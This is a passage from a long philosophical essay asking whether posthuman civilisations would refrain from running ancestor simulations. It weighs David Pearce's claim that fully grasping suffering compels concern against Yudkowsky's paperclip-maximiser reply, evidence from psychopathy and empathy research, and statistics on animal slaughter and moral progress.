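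Superintelligent advisers might not lead people to agree either, because people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians already do. People also may not want to follow the best advice. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that they couldn't justify the expense after years of ethical reflection, and buy it anyway.

Greater wealth may not make people much more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income.

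Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that much past moral progress happened because the victims of injustice protested and organised. People in a simulation could hardly do this if they did not know they had simulators.

Abstaining from ancestor simulations is an easier goal than reaching a future close to the best possible, which is what Moorhouse and MacAskill ask about. People can disagree about the best future and still agree on what to avoid. Someone who wants a universe full of pleasure and someone who wants one full of art could both refuse to repeat the slave trade. But Pearce's argument works only if almost everyone who could run ancestor simulations refuses, not just most people with power.

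In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader questions whether society should aim at the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compared that future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. The reader would rather improve the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters, even if it never finds the island. On this view, a civilisation could give up ancestor simulations as it gradually improved morally, without first finding the correct ethical theory. Pearce could accept that, but he would still need the improvement to reach the last few people who wanted to run the simulations.

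Moorhouse replies to another reader that it is coherent to trust that the future will converge on what is valuable. He thinks this hope may be harder to defend than it looks, but is "not totally doomed".

He and MacAskill have more hope for trade between people with different values. Someone who hates to see birds in cages can buy one and set it free. Posthumans who could not bear ancestor simulations might similarly pay others, who were only mildly curious about them, not to run any, so a civilisation could abstain even if its members disagreed about the ethics. But a devoted historian might refuse any price, and a cruel person could threaten to start simulations in order to be paid to stop. Civilisations that never meet could not trade.

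## Whether understanding suffering means being moved by it

Jane accepts every fact about the cow and eats the burger anyway, but she has never felt the cow's terror. Pearce thinks this ignorance lets her stay indifferent, and that a mind without it could not bring itself to rerun the Black Death.

His argument is scattered across the replies to critics on HedWeb, but it comes down to three claims:

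1. A mind that cannot grasp what another being's experience is like is missing some of the facts, so its failure is intellectual as well as moral.
2. Agony is disturbing by nature. The disturbance is part of the experience itself, and not a reaction that one mind might have to it and another might lack.
3. So any mind that fully grasped another being's agony would be disturbed by it and could not remain indifferent.

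A full-spectrum superintelligence would have this grasp by definition. Pearce expects such minds to exist because he thinks skill at reading other minds helped drive the evolution of human intelligence, and that superintelligences will take this skill much further. Technology may also give people direct access to each other's experiences. He prefaces his prediction with "rightly or wrongly, I assume", and the caution is appropriate, since we can't learn what posthumans will be like from a definition.

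### Predicting pain, knowing pain and wanting it to stop

A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can predict that a patient with one will pace the room, vomit and beg for morphine. A colleague who had a stone last year can predict the same behavior and also knows what the pain is like. We still can't tell which doctor will hurry to the patient. That depends on how much each wants to end someone else's pain, and the doctor who remembers the pain may be the more callous one.

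Pearce's argument starts from a superintelligence's ability to predict how people in pain behave. This is the part we can safely expect, since nobody could simulate a century accurately without it. He then claims that a mind ignorant of what pain is like would not really be superintelligent, so a superintelligence must also know how pain feels. Finally, he claims that agony is disturbing by nature, so a mind that knows how it feels would be moved by it.

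Pearce needs simulators that share a victim's agony to feel concern for the victim, but the nature of agony guarantees only that they would be upset themselves. If a simulator took on an exact copy of a burning woman's agony, it would desperately want its own agony to stop. It could do that by putting out the fire or by deleting its copy of the agony. People do something similar when they change the channel during a famine appeal. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, observers who were mainly upset themselves tended to leave if leaving was easy, while those who felt concern for the victim tended to help anyway.

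### The argument about paperclips

Pearce's remarks about Jane started a long argument in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, the introduction he was criticising. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI writer who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky believes that some moral claims are true, but that someone could build a powerful mind with no interest in them. In his view, a paperclip maximiser would know that it was making people unhappy and carry on anyway.

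Pearce asked how paperclips could come to matter so much to anything. He could imagine creating a human paperclip fetishist with electrodes in the brain's reward centres, or with indoctrination and a promise of virgins in the afterlife. The commenter Sarokrae pointed out that such a person would really want the pleasure or the virgins. If somebody moved the electrodes, the love of paperclips would fade. Yudkowsky's maximiser would want the paperclips themselves, and would value pleasure only if it led to more of them.

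Yudkowsky agreed with Sarokrae and explained how the machine would work. It has an accurate model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it always takes the action that it expects to produce the most paperclips. It has no need to feel anything. A follow-up comment lists what a superintelligence would have to be good at:

- predicting how many paperclips each possible action would produce;
- finding plans that would produce unusually many;
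- working out which minds, if someone built them, would be good at all of this.

These are questions of fact. Once a machine can answer them, an engineer can make it act on the answers. So Pearce would have to show why a superintelligence could not answer them to prove that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible.

Pearce said that he had originally thought the threat was an unconscious machine of this kind. He could not accept that the machine might also understand what suffering is like. Learning about consciousness would be a momentous discovery for a machine that had never been conscious, and he did not see how it could keep its goals afterwards. He wrote that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

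Another commenter reversed this argument, suggesting that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their appeal. Pearce reasonably replied that we know from our own lives that pleasure feels good and pain feels bad, whereas nobody has evidence of an experience of "clippiness" that feels good in some unrelated way. He tried to imagine a mind that had both, and admitted that he was floundering. But his reply is to people who think the maximiser has strange feelings, and Yudkowsky's maximiser doesn't need any.

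Yudkowsky tried again, arguing that he could work out how a paperclip maximiser would behave without having any urge to make paperclips himself. In the same way, the maximiser could work out how pleasure and pain control a human brain, how much Pearce wants happiness, and why Pearce writes about happiness as he does. Nothing Pearce did would surprise it. Pearce could still say that the maximiser lacked knowledge because it had never felt what he feels. Yudkowsky replied that, by that standard, Pearce did not know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, because if he did, he would be making paperclips too.

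Yudkowsky also argued that we mistakenly assume happiness must attract every mind that knows what it is like, because we have to imagine such a mind using our own, in which happiness is attractive.

A commenter called ArisKatsaris complained that the dispute was only about the word "understanding", which Pearce had stretched to include sympathy. Pearce answered that anyone who wants to understand bats should want to know how echolocation feels, not only how it works. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on any view about ethics. Most people would say that a scientist who had studied colour all her life but never seen any would learn something on first seeing red.

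But a superintelligence might never need to learn it. A commenter, wedrifid, compared the maximiser to a microchip engineer who could learn about analytic cubism if somebody paid her to, but would otherwise find it a distraction from her work. Pearce replied that a mind ignorant of such a basic feature of the world would not be superintelligent in any sense he recognised. He can use the word that way, but an ancestor simulation would need the same computing power whatever we called the mind running it.

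### Whether a perfect model would feel pain itself

A commenter called Kawoomba argued that the maximiser could know pain after all. If functionalists are right, a model that predicts a person almost perfectly would feel what that person feels, so the maximiser would contain real agony.

Another commenter answered that this would change nothing unless the suffering part controlled the machine's plans or movements, just as painting "suffering is wrong" on a stone would not make it swerve to avoid someone's head.

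The same is true of any simulator. If a posthuman simulates a woman burning at the stake and functionalists are right, her agony exists in the posthuman's computer. But she feels it, not the posthuman who decides whether the program keeps running. Pearce would say that the posthuman has not understood her agony until it becomes part of the posthuman's own unified experience, alongside its other thoughts.

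If fully understanding an agony means feeling it, then every act of full understanding adds another agony to the world. A posthuman who wanted to understand Auschwitz completely would have to feel what each prisoner felt. A civilisation that shared Pearce's ethics would therefore avoid full understanding and decide whether to run ancestor simulations after experiencing something milder, perhaps a few seconds of the pain.

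Pearce's third claim is about minds that fully grasp agony. It doesn't cover minds that have felt a little agony and inferred the rest, though a few seconds of burning would probably deter most people from simulating it.

### Whether anyone can feel agony and not mind

One participant in the discussion, who thought that Pearce might be partly right, separated two claims that Pearce's argument needs. The first is that a mind cannot feel anguish without wanting it to stop. The second is that a mind must feel anguish to know all the facts about it.

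People do seem able to feel mild pain without wanting to avoid it. A commenter called CCC said that the needle at a blood donation clinic hurts without being disturbing, and noted that some people seek out pain. Pearce replied that nobody relishes being waterboarded or enjoys uncontrollable panic. He thinks masochists are no exception, because the ritual makes their brains release natural opioids, and a drug that blocks opioids would end their enjoyment.

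People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't mind it, and some of them smile when a doctor pricks them. This is a harder case for Pearce's claim that agony is disturbing. He could accept their reports and say that whatever they feel, it isn't agony. But then his claim would be true only because he doesn't count an experience as agony unless it is disturbing.

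A stronger motive can override even a disturbing experience. CCC suggested that if the maximiser valued paperclips a million times more than pleasure, pain would hardly affect what it did. Likewise, a hunger striker knows her own hunger completely, because she feels it, and can still refuse food. If perfectly understanding one's own suffering doesn't always lead a person to end it, we can't expect perfectly understanding someone else's to always do so.

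Pearce compared the maximiser to an inventor working on a perpetual motion machine. An inventor who understood the second law of thermodynamics would stop, and so would a maximiser consumed by unbearable agony. But the inventor stops because the machine cannot work, whereas an ancestor simulation may work very well. The maximiser's own agony might well stop it from doing anything, but we can infer little from that about how it would respond to ours.

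### Sadists

A sadist seems to be an obvious counterexample, because he knows that his victim is suffering and continues for that reason. Pearce argues on HedWeb that the sadist has misrepresented what the victim feels. As he watches, his brain releases opioids, which give his picture of the victim's panic a pleasant tone that the panic itself doesn't have. Pearce compares him to a person with an electrode in the part of the brain that makes things seem funny, who would laugh even at the sight of their own child drowning. The funniness would seem to belong to the scene, but that would be a mistake.

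The comparison fails because the sadist doesn't think the victim's terror is pleasant for her. He enjoys it because he knows how bad it is for her, and he would be disappointed to learn that she was acting. A football supporter who delights in the other side's misery also understands what misery is. In both cases the pleasure is a response to the other person's state, and it can depend on understanding that state correctly.

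Pearce could reply that a mind representing the panic with complete accuracy could not feel pleasure at the same time, because nobody can panic uncontrollably and enjoy it. That may be true at any one moment, but a sadist could experience the panic first and inflict it later, after it had passed. This is easier for humans because our memories of pain are faint. Posthumans might remember an agony as vividly as if they were still in it, so Pearce's argument is more plausible for them.

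Most of the simulators who worry Pearce would not be sadists. A historian simulating 1914 would take no pleasure in the deaths at the Marne. She would understand the suffering only faintly, without mistaking it for something pleasant. Pearce says that fidelity is a matter of degree, so we need to know how much of it would make her stop, but he gives no estimate.

### Psychopaths

Another critic in the discussion, shminux, argued that understanding a feeling does not mean sharing it. He said that psychopaths, for example, know very well what other people feel and use the knowledge to manipulate them. Pearce replied that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit, since they suffer from an extreme form of the egocentric illusion. He suspected that all humans are partly psychopathic by posthuman standards.

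Psychologists call the two things shminux was separating cognitive empathy, which is working out what another being thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something of what that being feels. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* notes that empathy also has a motivational side, the wish to respond appropriately. It reports some evidence that psychopathic people are less accurate than others at judging emotions, although studies of women have not always found the same effects. So the psychopath who reads other people perfectly is partly a myth, which counts in Pearce's favour.

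Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* says that participants watched clips of a hand being hurt, imagined what the person in the clip was feeling, and had the same things done to their own hands. The researchers then compared the brain activity from watching with the activity from real pain. The two overlapped less in the offenders than in the comparison group when participants simply watched, but the overlap was similar in both groups when the offenders were told to imagine the other person's feelings. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, a review, says more cautiously that the difference became smaller.

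This suggests that the offenders could produce the response but usually didn't. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* makes a similar point about earlier research. Most experiments had only recorded people's reactions to pictures or sounds. These experiments showed how psychopaths respond when nobody asks anything of them, but not whether they were unable to respond or just less attentive or motivated.

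A larger study found less evidence of a hidden ability. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored at least 30 out of 40 on the standard psychopathy checklist, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The men looked at pictures of bodily injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to somebody else. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, the psychopathic men showed activity in regions linked to empathy when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's. When they imagined another person's pain, they showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward. They may have enjoyed the thought, but the region is active in too many other situations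 for a scan to show that.

The two studies used different materials and instructions, which may explain why deliberate imagining had a larger effect in Meffert's. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* warns that her result is hard to interpret because it consists only of neural data. Neither experiment tested whether the offenders would give anything up to spare another person pain.

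Decety and colleagues' result could support Pearce's view. The psychopathic prisoners they studied responded to pain when they imagined it as their own, but their response was incomplete when they imagined it as someone else's, which is roughly what Pearce means by a failure to represent another point of view. Meffert's result is harder to reconcile with his view. If people can have the ability to share pain and not use it, posthumans could have a far greater ability and not use it either, especially when a project they cared about depended on that.

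Responses to others' pain also vary among men with no psychiatric diagnosis. In *Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits*, Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues (2015) found that men with more of the callous and manipulative traits of psychopathy responded less to others' pain in brain regions such as the anterior insula. Men with more of the traits linked to an antisocial lifestyle responded more strongly. So a strong brain response to others' pain doesn't guarantee that a person treats others well.

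### People who feel other people's sensations

On HedWeb, Pearce dismisses the idea of a "Cow Satan", presumably a being that would understand cows completely and torment them. He asks why mirror-touch synaesthetes don't wantonly harm each other. Mirror-touch synaesthetes feel a touch on their own bodies when they see somebody else touched, so they come closer than most people to sharing another being's sensations.

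Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward (2007) tested ten people with mirror-touch synaesthesia and found that they scored higher than other people on the part of an empathy questionnaire that measures emotional reactions to others, but not on the parts that measure cognitive empathy and social skills. Pearce would expect this result if sharing sensations makes people care. But when Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2016) studied a larger group, they found no heightened empathy. They also found that mirror-touch synaesthesia can occur in autistic people.

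Feeling a phantom tap on the cheek is very different from feeling another person's agony, so neither study shows what complete sharing would do. But they do weaken Pearce's rhetorical question. Mirror-touch synaesthetes don't generally harm each other, but neither do most people who feel nothing when they watch a stranger being touched.

### Whether intelligence brings empathy

Pearce expects minds to become better at sharing experiences as they become more intelligent. Among humans, the connection is weak. Baker and colleagues (2014) pooled studies that used the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, in which people name an emotion from a photograph of somebody's eyes. Scores correlated with intelligence at about 0.24, so intelligence accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The test measures cognitive empathy, the ability to recognize what others feel, so a torturer could do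 well on it.

There is less evidence that intelligence makes people care about others. If it did, more intelligent people should be noticeably less psychopathic. O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined studies of intelligence and several unpleasant personality traits, including psychopathy, and found no consistent support for the idea that callous people tend to be more intelligent, or for the idea that they are callous to make up for a lack of intelligence.

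Human intelligence varies over a small range, and Pearce could say that greater intelligence produces more empathy only far beyond that range. He could also say that intelligence tests measure the narrow ability he contrasts with full-spectrum superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but it means that he cannot rely on a general growth in intelligence to produce the empathy he needs, and posthumans would have to develop it separately.

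### Whether empathy would lead to the right decision

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy is a bad guide to what we should do. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up whatever we point it at and leaves the rest dark. We feel more for people who are attractive, nearby or similar to us.

He cites an experiment by Batson's group about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would relieve her pain. Participants could move her ahead of other children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third did, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. Sheri was fictional, but the participants didn't know that. Their sympathy for her made them less fair to the other children, whom nobody had described.

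Empathy also responds weakly to the number of people suffering. Bloom describes research in which people offered about as much money to save one child as to save eight, and much more to save the one child when they learned the child's name and saw a photograph. A simulator with empathy like ours might grieve for one accused witch and feel nothing for the victims of a plague, or might rerun all of history to bring back one person it loved.

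Pearce's superintelligences would not have this fault, because they would take in every point of view impartially, including the happy ones. But if grasping an agony gives a mind a reason to prevent it, grasping a joy should give it a reason to create it. Pearce seems to accept this, since he suggested to Yudkowsky that a paperclip maximiser that discovered bliss might trade all its paperclips for more of it. A mind that fully grasped human history would be drawn to its joys as well as horrified by its suffering, and would still have to weigh one against the other.

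Bloom recommends compassion, by which he means caring about others and wanting them to do well without sharing their pain. A good doctor can work this way all day, but would soon be unable to help anyone if she felt every patient's agony. This gives Pearce another way to reach his conclusion, because a compassionate posthuman could refuse to run ancestor simulations without feeling anyone's distress. But that posthuman would already have to care about strangers, and Pearce's argument was supposed to explain where that concern comes from.

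### From human minds to posthuman ones

Psychopaths and mirror-touch synaesthetes show at most how abilities can occur separately in a human brain. No human has ever completely grasped another's agony, so these cases cannot show what would happen in a mind that did. Pearce can therefore dismiss every callous person as someone whose grasp was incomplete. This protects his claim from counterexamples, but it also means that no human can be evidence for it.

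The human evidence does count against a weaker claim that is easily confused with Pearce's, that each gain in understanding brings a gain in concern. If that were true, torturers would be less effective, because learning what makes their victims suffer would also make them more concerned for them. Pearce's conclusion about ancestor simulations depends on how posthumans would behave with the understanding they actually had, which could be far from complete.

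If posthumans descend from us, evolution gives some reason to expect them to start out with affective empathy, because mammals that responded to their young's distress probably raised more of them. But posthumans could redesign their minds. A civilisation might reduce affective empathy because it made its members miserable or unfair, as Bloom's examples suggest it can, and keep cognitive empathy because it was useful.

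A further difficulty is that the posthumans Pearce hopes for, after thousands of years without pain, would never have felt it. They would know agony only from records, testimony and very accurate models of how people in pain behave, which is about as well as we know echolocation. To know it better, they would have to give themselves or someone else the capacity to suffer again.

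## What humanity's treatment of animals suggests

Pearce expects minds to care more about the suffering of others as they become more intelligent. Humans are the most intelligent species we know of, and we farm and kill hundreds of billions of animals a year, including tens of billions of birds and mammals. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability as humans to feel pain and discomfort. If people can believe this about animals and still farm them, posthumans might know that simulated people suffer and still run the simulations.

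Our treatment of animals shows how minds with an ordinary knowledge of suffering behave, and a civilisation may have no better knowledge when it builds its first planet-sized computer. This evidence can't refute Pearce's claim about minds that fully grasp suffering, because humans don't fully grasp it.

### Counting the animals

Countries reported slaughtering 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which adds up their reports to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. At that rate, people slaughter as many land animals in fourteen months as there have ever been humans, by Bostrom's estimate. Most are chickens. Ducks come second, at 4.2 billion, and outnumber pigs, sheep and cattle combined. The total is incomplete because some countries report late or leave out some species. It also excludes the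 male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

Countries report fish to the FAO by weight rather than by number. To estimate the number killed, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, divided the tonnage of each species by its typical weight at slaughter. For example, if a country produces 1,000 tonnes of barramundi that weigh between 500 and 900 grams each, it has killed between 1.1 and 2 million fish. Where the researchers had no weights for a species, they used the weights of related species. They work for Fishcount and Compassion in World Farming, which want better treatment for fish, but they explain their method and give wide ranges.

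Fishcount has since extended the estimates to 2022 and made similar ones for crustaceans. Mood and Brooke (2024) made similar estimates for wild fish in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*.

| Animals | Deaths a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals, 2024 | 87.9 billion | Count, with gaps |
| Farmed fish, 2022 | 133 billion (86 to 181 billion) | Estimate |
| Farmed crustaceans, 2022 | 630 billion (310 to 950 billion) | Estimate |
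| Wild fish, yearly average for 2000–2019 | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Estimate |

These are numbers of deaths, so a hen that lived well and died painlessly adds as much to the total as one that spent her life in a cage. The separate evidence of suffering is stronger for some animals than for others. Few scientists doubt that mammals and birds feel pain. Fish detect harmful stimuli and, according to research that Mood and colleagues cite, seem to be in a bad state afterwards. The World Organisation for Animal Health advises farmers to stun fish before killing them, but most farmed fish suffocate in air or icy slurry without being stunned. Between 70% and 72% of farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter.

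The evidence for crustaceans is more mixed. A 2021 review for the British government by the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues found strong evidence of sentience in crabs, but much less in the commonly farmed shrimps, which few researchers had studied. Fishcount's *numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* estimates that shrimps and prawns make up 230 to 780 billion of the crustacean total. Even if no crustacean feels anything, that leaves about 220 billion land animals and farmed fish a year.

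### Whether richer societies do less harm

World meat production rose 63% between 1999 and 2024, from 230 million tonnes (Protein Report, *World meat production*) to 374 million (FAO, *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024*, 2025). The human population grew by about a third over the same period.

The number of animals has grown even faster than the weight of meat, because people have turned to smaller animals. The average person ate 2.86 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kilograms in 2022, according to the advocacy news site Sentient Media, while consumption of most other meats barely changed. One cow yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens. The number of farmed fish also grew faster than their weight. Between 1990 and 2019, fish farming's output by weight rose 6.5-fold, while the estimated number of fish rose ninefold.

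People eat more meat as they get richer. *How Far Are We from the Planetary Health Diet?* compares diets with national income and finds no level of income at which consumption of red meat or seafood stops rising. Each extra $10,000 of GDP per person is associated with about 20 more grams of red meat a day. *Are We Approaching Peak Meat Consumption?* (Whitton, Bogueva and colleagues, 2021) followed 35 countries from 2000 to 2019 and found that consumption had peaked in several but was still rising in many emerging economies, probably because more people could afford meat. Both findings can be true because a rich country can eat less meat than it did ten years ago and still eat far more than a poor one.

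Rich people can most easily afford alternatives to meat, but on the whole they have used their money to buy more meat. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that posthumans will be kind because their wealth will make kindness easy.

### Why people who dislike cruelty keep paying for it

Most people who buy chicken would be horrified to watch someone torment a hen, but they never have to watch because farms and slaughterhouses are out of sight. In the Sentience Institute's survey, three-quarters of American adults said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimates that about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, so most of those people must be wrong.

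Greater intelligence might not end this kind of ignorance. Anyone with a phone can already find out how farmers keep hens, but most people don't. A posthuman studying how often nuclear wars break out would need only the totals, and would have no more reason to watch one simulated family than a shopper has to visit a farm.

Habit also keeps people eating meat, since they start long before they are old enough to question it. Posthumans would have no habit of running ancestor simulations at first, but they might develop one if they ran them for centuries in the belief that nobody inside could feel. If they then learned that they were wrong, historians would already have built careers on the results.

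Of the causes of animal suffering on farms, price is the one that greater intelligence would be most likely to remove. People buy factory-farmed chicken because it is cheap, and a much more capable civilisation could presumably make an equally good substitute for less.

People also persuade themselves that animals' minds are simpler than they really are. Loughnan and colleagues (2010) gave students either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to care about animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. A more intelligent person might be better at resisting such self-serving beliefs, or better at defending them. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* found that people who scored higher on cognitive ability favoured their own political side more, which points towards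 the second possibility. This is only indirect evidence about animals, because it concerns rival groups of humans. But a simulator would find it easier than a farmer to hold convenient beliefs, because nobody can check from outside whether a program feels anything.

Finally, animals cannot vote, sue or go on strike, so they depend on humans who choose to speak for them. Simulated people would be at least as dependent on posthumans, however intelligent those posthumans were.

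### Whether more intelligent people treat animals better

In *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*, Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007) compared IQ at age ten with diet at age thirty for 8,170 people from a survey of those born in Great Britain in one week of April 1970. Of these, 366 (4.5%) called themselves vegetarian. The vegetarian men had an average childhood IQ of 106.1, compared with 100.6 for the other men. For women, the averages were 104.0 and 99.0.

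Each additional 15 points of childhood IQ multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.38. After the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and education, the figure fell to 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.36. The effect is real but small. If 4.5% of people with an IQ of 100 are vegetarian, multiplying the odds by 1.38 implies that about 6% of people with an IQ of 115 are.

If the trend continued upwards at the larger figure, half of people with an IQ of about 240 would be vegetarian, and only one in 100 million people with an IQ of about 1,100 would eat meat. This isn't a forecast, because IQ scores have no meaning that far from the average, but it gives an idea of how far a mild tendency among humans is from the near-universal abstention that Pearce's argument requires.

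The study has other limits. A third of the self-described vegetarians ate fish or chicken, though leaving them out hardly changed the result. The nine vegans had an average childhood IQ of only 95, which would count against Pearce's view, but nine people are too few to support a conclusion. More than half of the 17,198 people born into the survey are missing from the analysis, and those included had somewhat higher childhood scores. Gale and colleagues also suggest that vegetarianism may be linked to intelligence in the same way as a preference for certain newspapers, with little connection to ethics or health. But the vegetarians were more likely to work for charities or in education, so some may have chosen both their jobs and their diets for moral reasons.

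Pearce could reply that he never expected a high IQ without empathy to make people treat animals better. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* cites research in which vegetarians tended to be more empathetic than meat-eaters towards both humans and other animals. This finding fits his view better than the IQ results do, although giving up meat might itself make people more willing to sympathise with animals.

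Other experiments test how reasoning affects people's concern for animals. In *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) told some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, then asked them to divide $100 between a charity for humans and one for animals. Those relying on emotion gave the human charity $55 on average, and those relying on reason gave it $73. But when the choice was between dogs and pigs, those relying on reason split the money more evenly, giving dogs $63 on average rather than $74.

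In the experiments, reasoning made people fairer between one animal and another, but it also made them favour humans more. Participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans deserved a much higher moral status, and they relied on that belief more when they deliberated. A later experiment only partly reproduced the results, and people told to use their reason still fall far short of superintelligence. Still, the experiments don't support the idea that people neglect animals only because they haven't thought about it.

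People apparently become more speciesist as they grow up, meaning more inclined to favour a being merely because of its species. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) told children aged six to ten and adults, in the United States and Spain, about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain equally. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. The adults, who presumably knew more and reasoned better, were more likely than the children to choose the human, even when the monkey was exactly as clever.

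According to *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, adults give humans more moral protection than animals even when the animal has greater mental abilities, and even when the human cannot suffer. False beliefs about animal minds therefore don't fully explain this preference, and a superintelligence could correct every mistaken belief about pigs without changing it. Philosophers who know the facts also disagree about it. *The Speciesism Debate* contrasts Peter Singer, who considers speciesism a prejudice like racism, with Bernard Williams, who thought that being human matters morally in its own right.

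However, people can prefer to save a human from a sinking boat and still be kind to monkeys. None of these experiments tested whether people would let an animal suffer for something trivial. Most people would say no, but they allow it in practice when they buy food produced by making animals suffer.

### The widening moral circle

Singer is more hopeful about the long run. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he compares reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. Someone who wants to justify his conduct to his neighbours has to give reasons they can accept, so he can't just say that his own interests matter most. Once he grants that his neighbours' interests count as much as his own, it becomes hard to explain why a foreigner's don't, and eventually why a pig's don't. The moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account for their own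 sake, therefore tends to grow. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker used the same image and suggested that better abstract reasoning had helped reduce violence.

History gives this view some support. In 1700 slavery was ordinary in much of the world, and someone who judged the future by the past would have expected it to last forever. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012, and Britain legally recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient in 2022. Perhaps our treatment of animals reflects an early stage of moral progress that posthumans will have completed.

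But concern has spread unevenly. Many people who would go to great lengths for a sick dog never think about pigs, and laws that protect mammals often ignore fish. In his essay *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern Branwen objects that believers in moral progress count the beings who have entered the circle of moral concern but not those who have left it. Many societies once felt strong obligations to gods and dead ancestors, and most modern people have dropped these, usually on the ground that gods and spirits don't exist. They would say they were correcting a mistake, and a simulator who thought that programs could not feel would say the same about excluding us.

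The number of animals slaughtered is a more serious problem for the optimists. Singer published *Animal Liberation*, which inspired much of the modern animal movement, in 1975. Its readers have won many welfare laws since then, but the number of land animals slaughtered has risen nearly every year. Concern and harm could grow together because arguments and campaigns spread concern, while harm depends mostly on how many people can afford meat and how cheaply farmers can produce it. A posthuman civilisation might similarly become kinder on average while cheaper computing allowed its least kind members to simulate more suffering than ever.

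### Cultivated meat and cage bans

Optimists often put more hope in substitutes for animal products than in persuasion. Producers can grow cultivated meat from animal cells without slaughtering the animal. If it became cheaper than farmed chicken, people could stop harming chickens without becoming more moral, since hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer.

Cultivated meat is nowhere near that stage. In 2025 American regulators cleared cultivated salmon and pork fat, and Australia and New Zealand allowed cultivated quail, but these products were scarce and expensive. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska banned the sale of cultivated meat that year, and Indiana and Texas suspended it for two years. Florida and Alabama had already banned it in 2024.

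Cage bans have also advanced slowly. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an end to caged farming, but it missed that deadline and was still consulting the public in late 2025. In January 2026 the British government proposed phasing out the remaining cages for laying hens by 2032. The U.S. Justice Department sued California in 2025 over its animal welfare rules for egg production, arguing that they raised prices.

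The American bans on cultivated meat count against the view that suffering will end once people no longer need the practices that cause it. Some supporters of the bans said openly that they wanted to protect ranchers, so a harmful practice can have defenders who would lose if it ended. But legislators gave up very little by banning a product that almost nobody could buy, and they might find it harder to keep cultivated meat from voters if it were cheap.

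### Whether simulated people are like farmed animals

Most simulators would probably resemble meat-eaters, in that the suffering they caused would be a by-product of something they wanted. Someone who buys a chicken breast would be just as happy if the chicken had felt nothing, and a historian simulating 1914 would be just as happy with unconscious soldiers.

This is good news if the simulator can get what it wants in another way. Even a slightly compassionate historian would use an unconscious model that predicted wars correctly if it took no more computing power, much as a diner might choose cultivated meat. However, an accurate substitute may be harder to find for history than for chicken, because people's feelings greatly affect the course of history, while a chicken's feelings don't affect its taste. No substitute will satisfy simulators who want to bring back the dead, just as none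 will satisfy diners who insist on meat from an animal.

Simulated people would have an advantage over chickens because they could describe their suffering in words that a simulator could understand. If the simulators were our descendants, they might also see us as family. The experiments on speciesism are encouraging because people protected humans for being human, whatever their abilities. But posthumans might no longer think of themselves as human, or might regard simulated humans as software, as we regard pigs as livestock.

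Animal farming is also much harder to give up than ancestor simulations would be. Billions of people enjoy meat every day, and many livelihoods depend on it, while few posthumans would miss the simulations. In this respect, our treatment of animals is probably too pessimistic a guide to what most posthumans would do.

The comparison with animals understates how much suffering a small minority could cause. If 99% of people gave up animal products, farmers would kill roughly 99% fewer animals, because each person who still ate meat could only eat so much. A simulator has no such limit, so if 99% of posthuman civilisations abstained from running ancestor simulations, the rest could still create far more people than had ever lived outside a simulation.

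## Whether posthuman values can be predicted at all

A sceptic can argue that the evidence from slaughterhouses, psychopaths and billionaires is all about humans, and that posthumans may be too different from us for it to apply. Pearce raises this objection to his own view on HedWeb. We may be no better able to understand posthumans' purposes than a beetle is to understand ours. They might run ancestor simulations for reasons we lack the concepts to express, or create us as a side effect of something else. If we are copies of people who really lived, our ignorance might have been copied too, since the originals knew nothing about any simulators.

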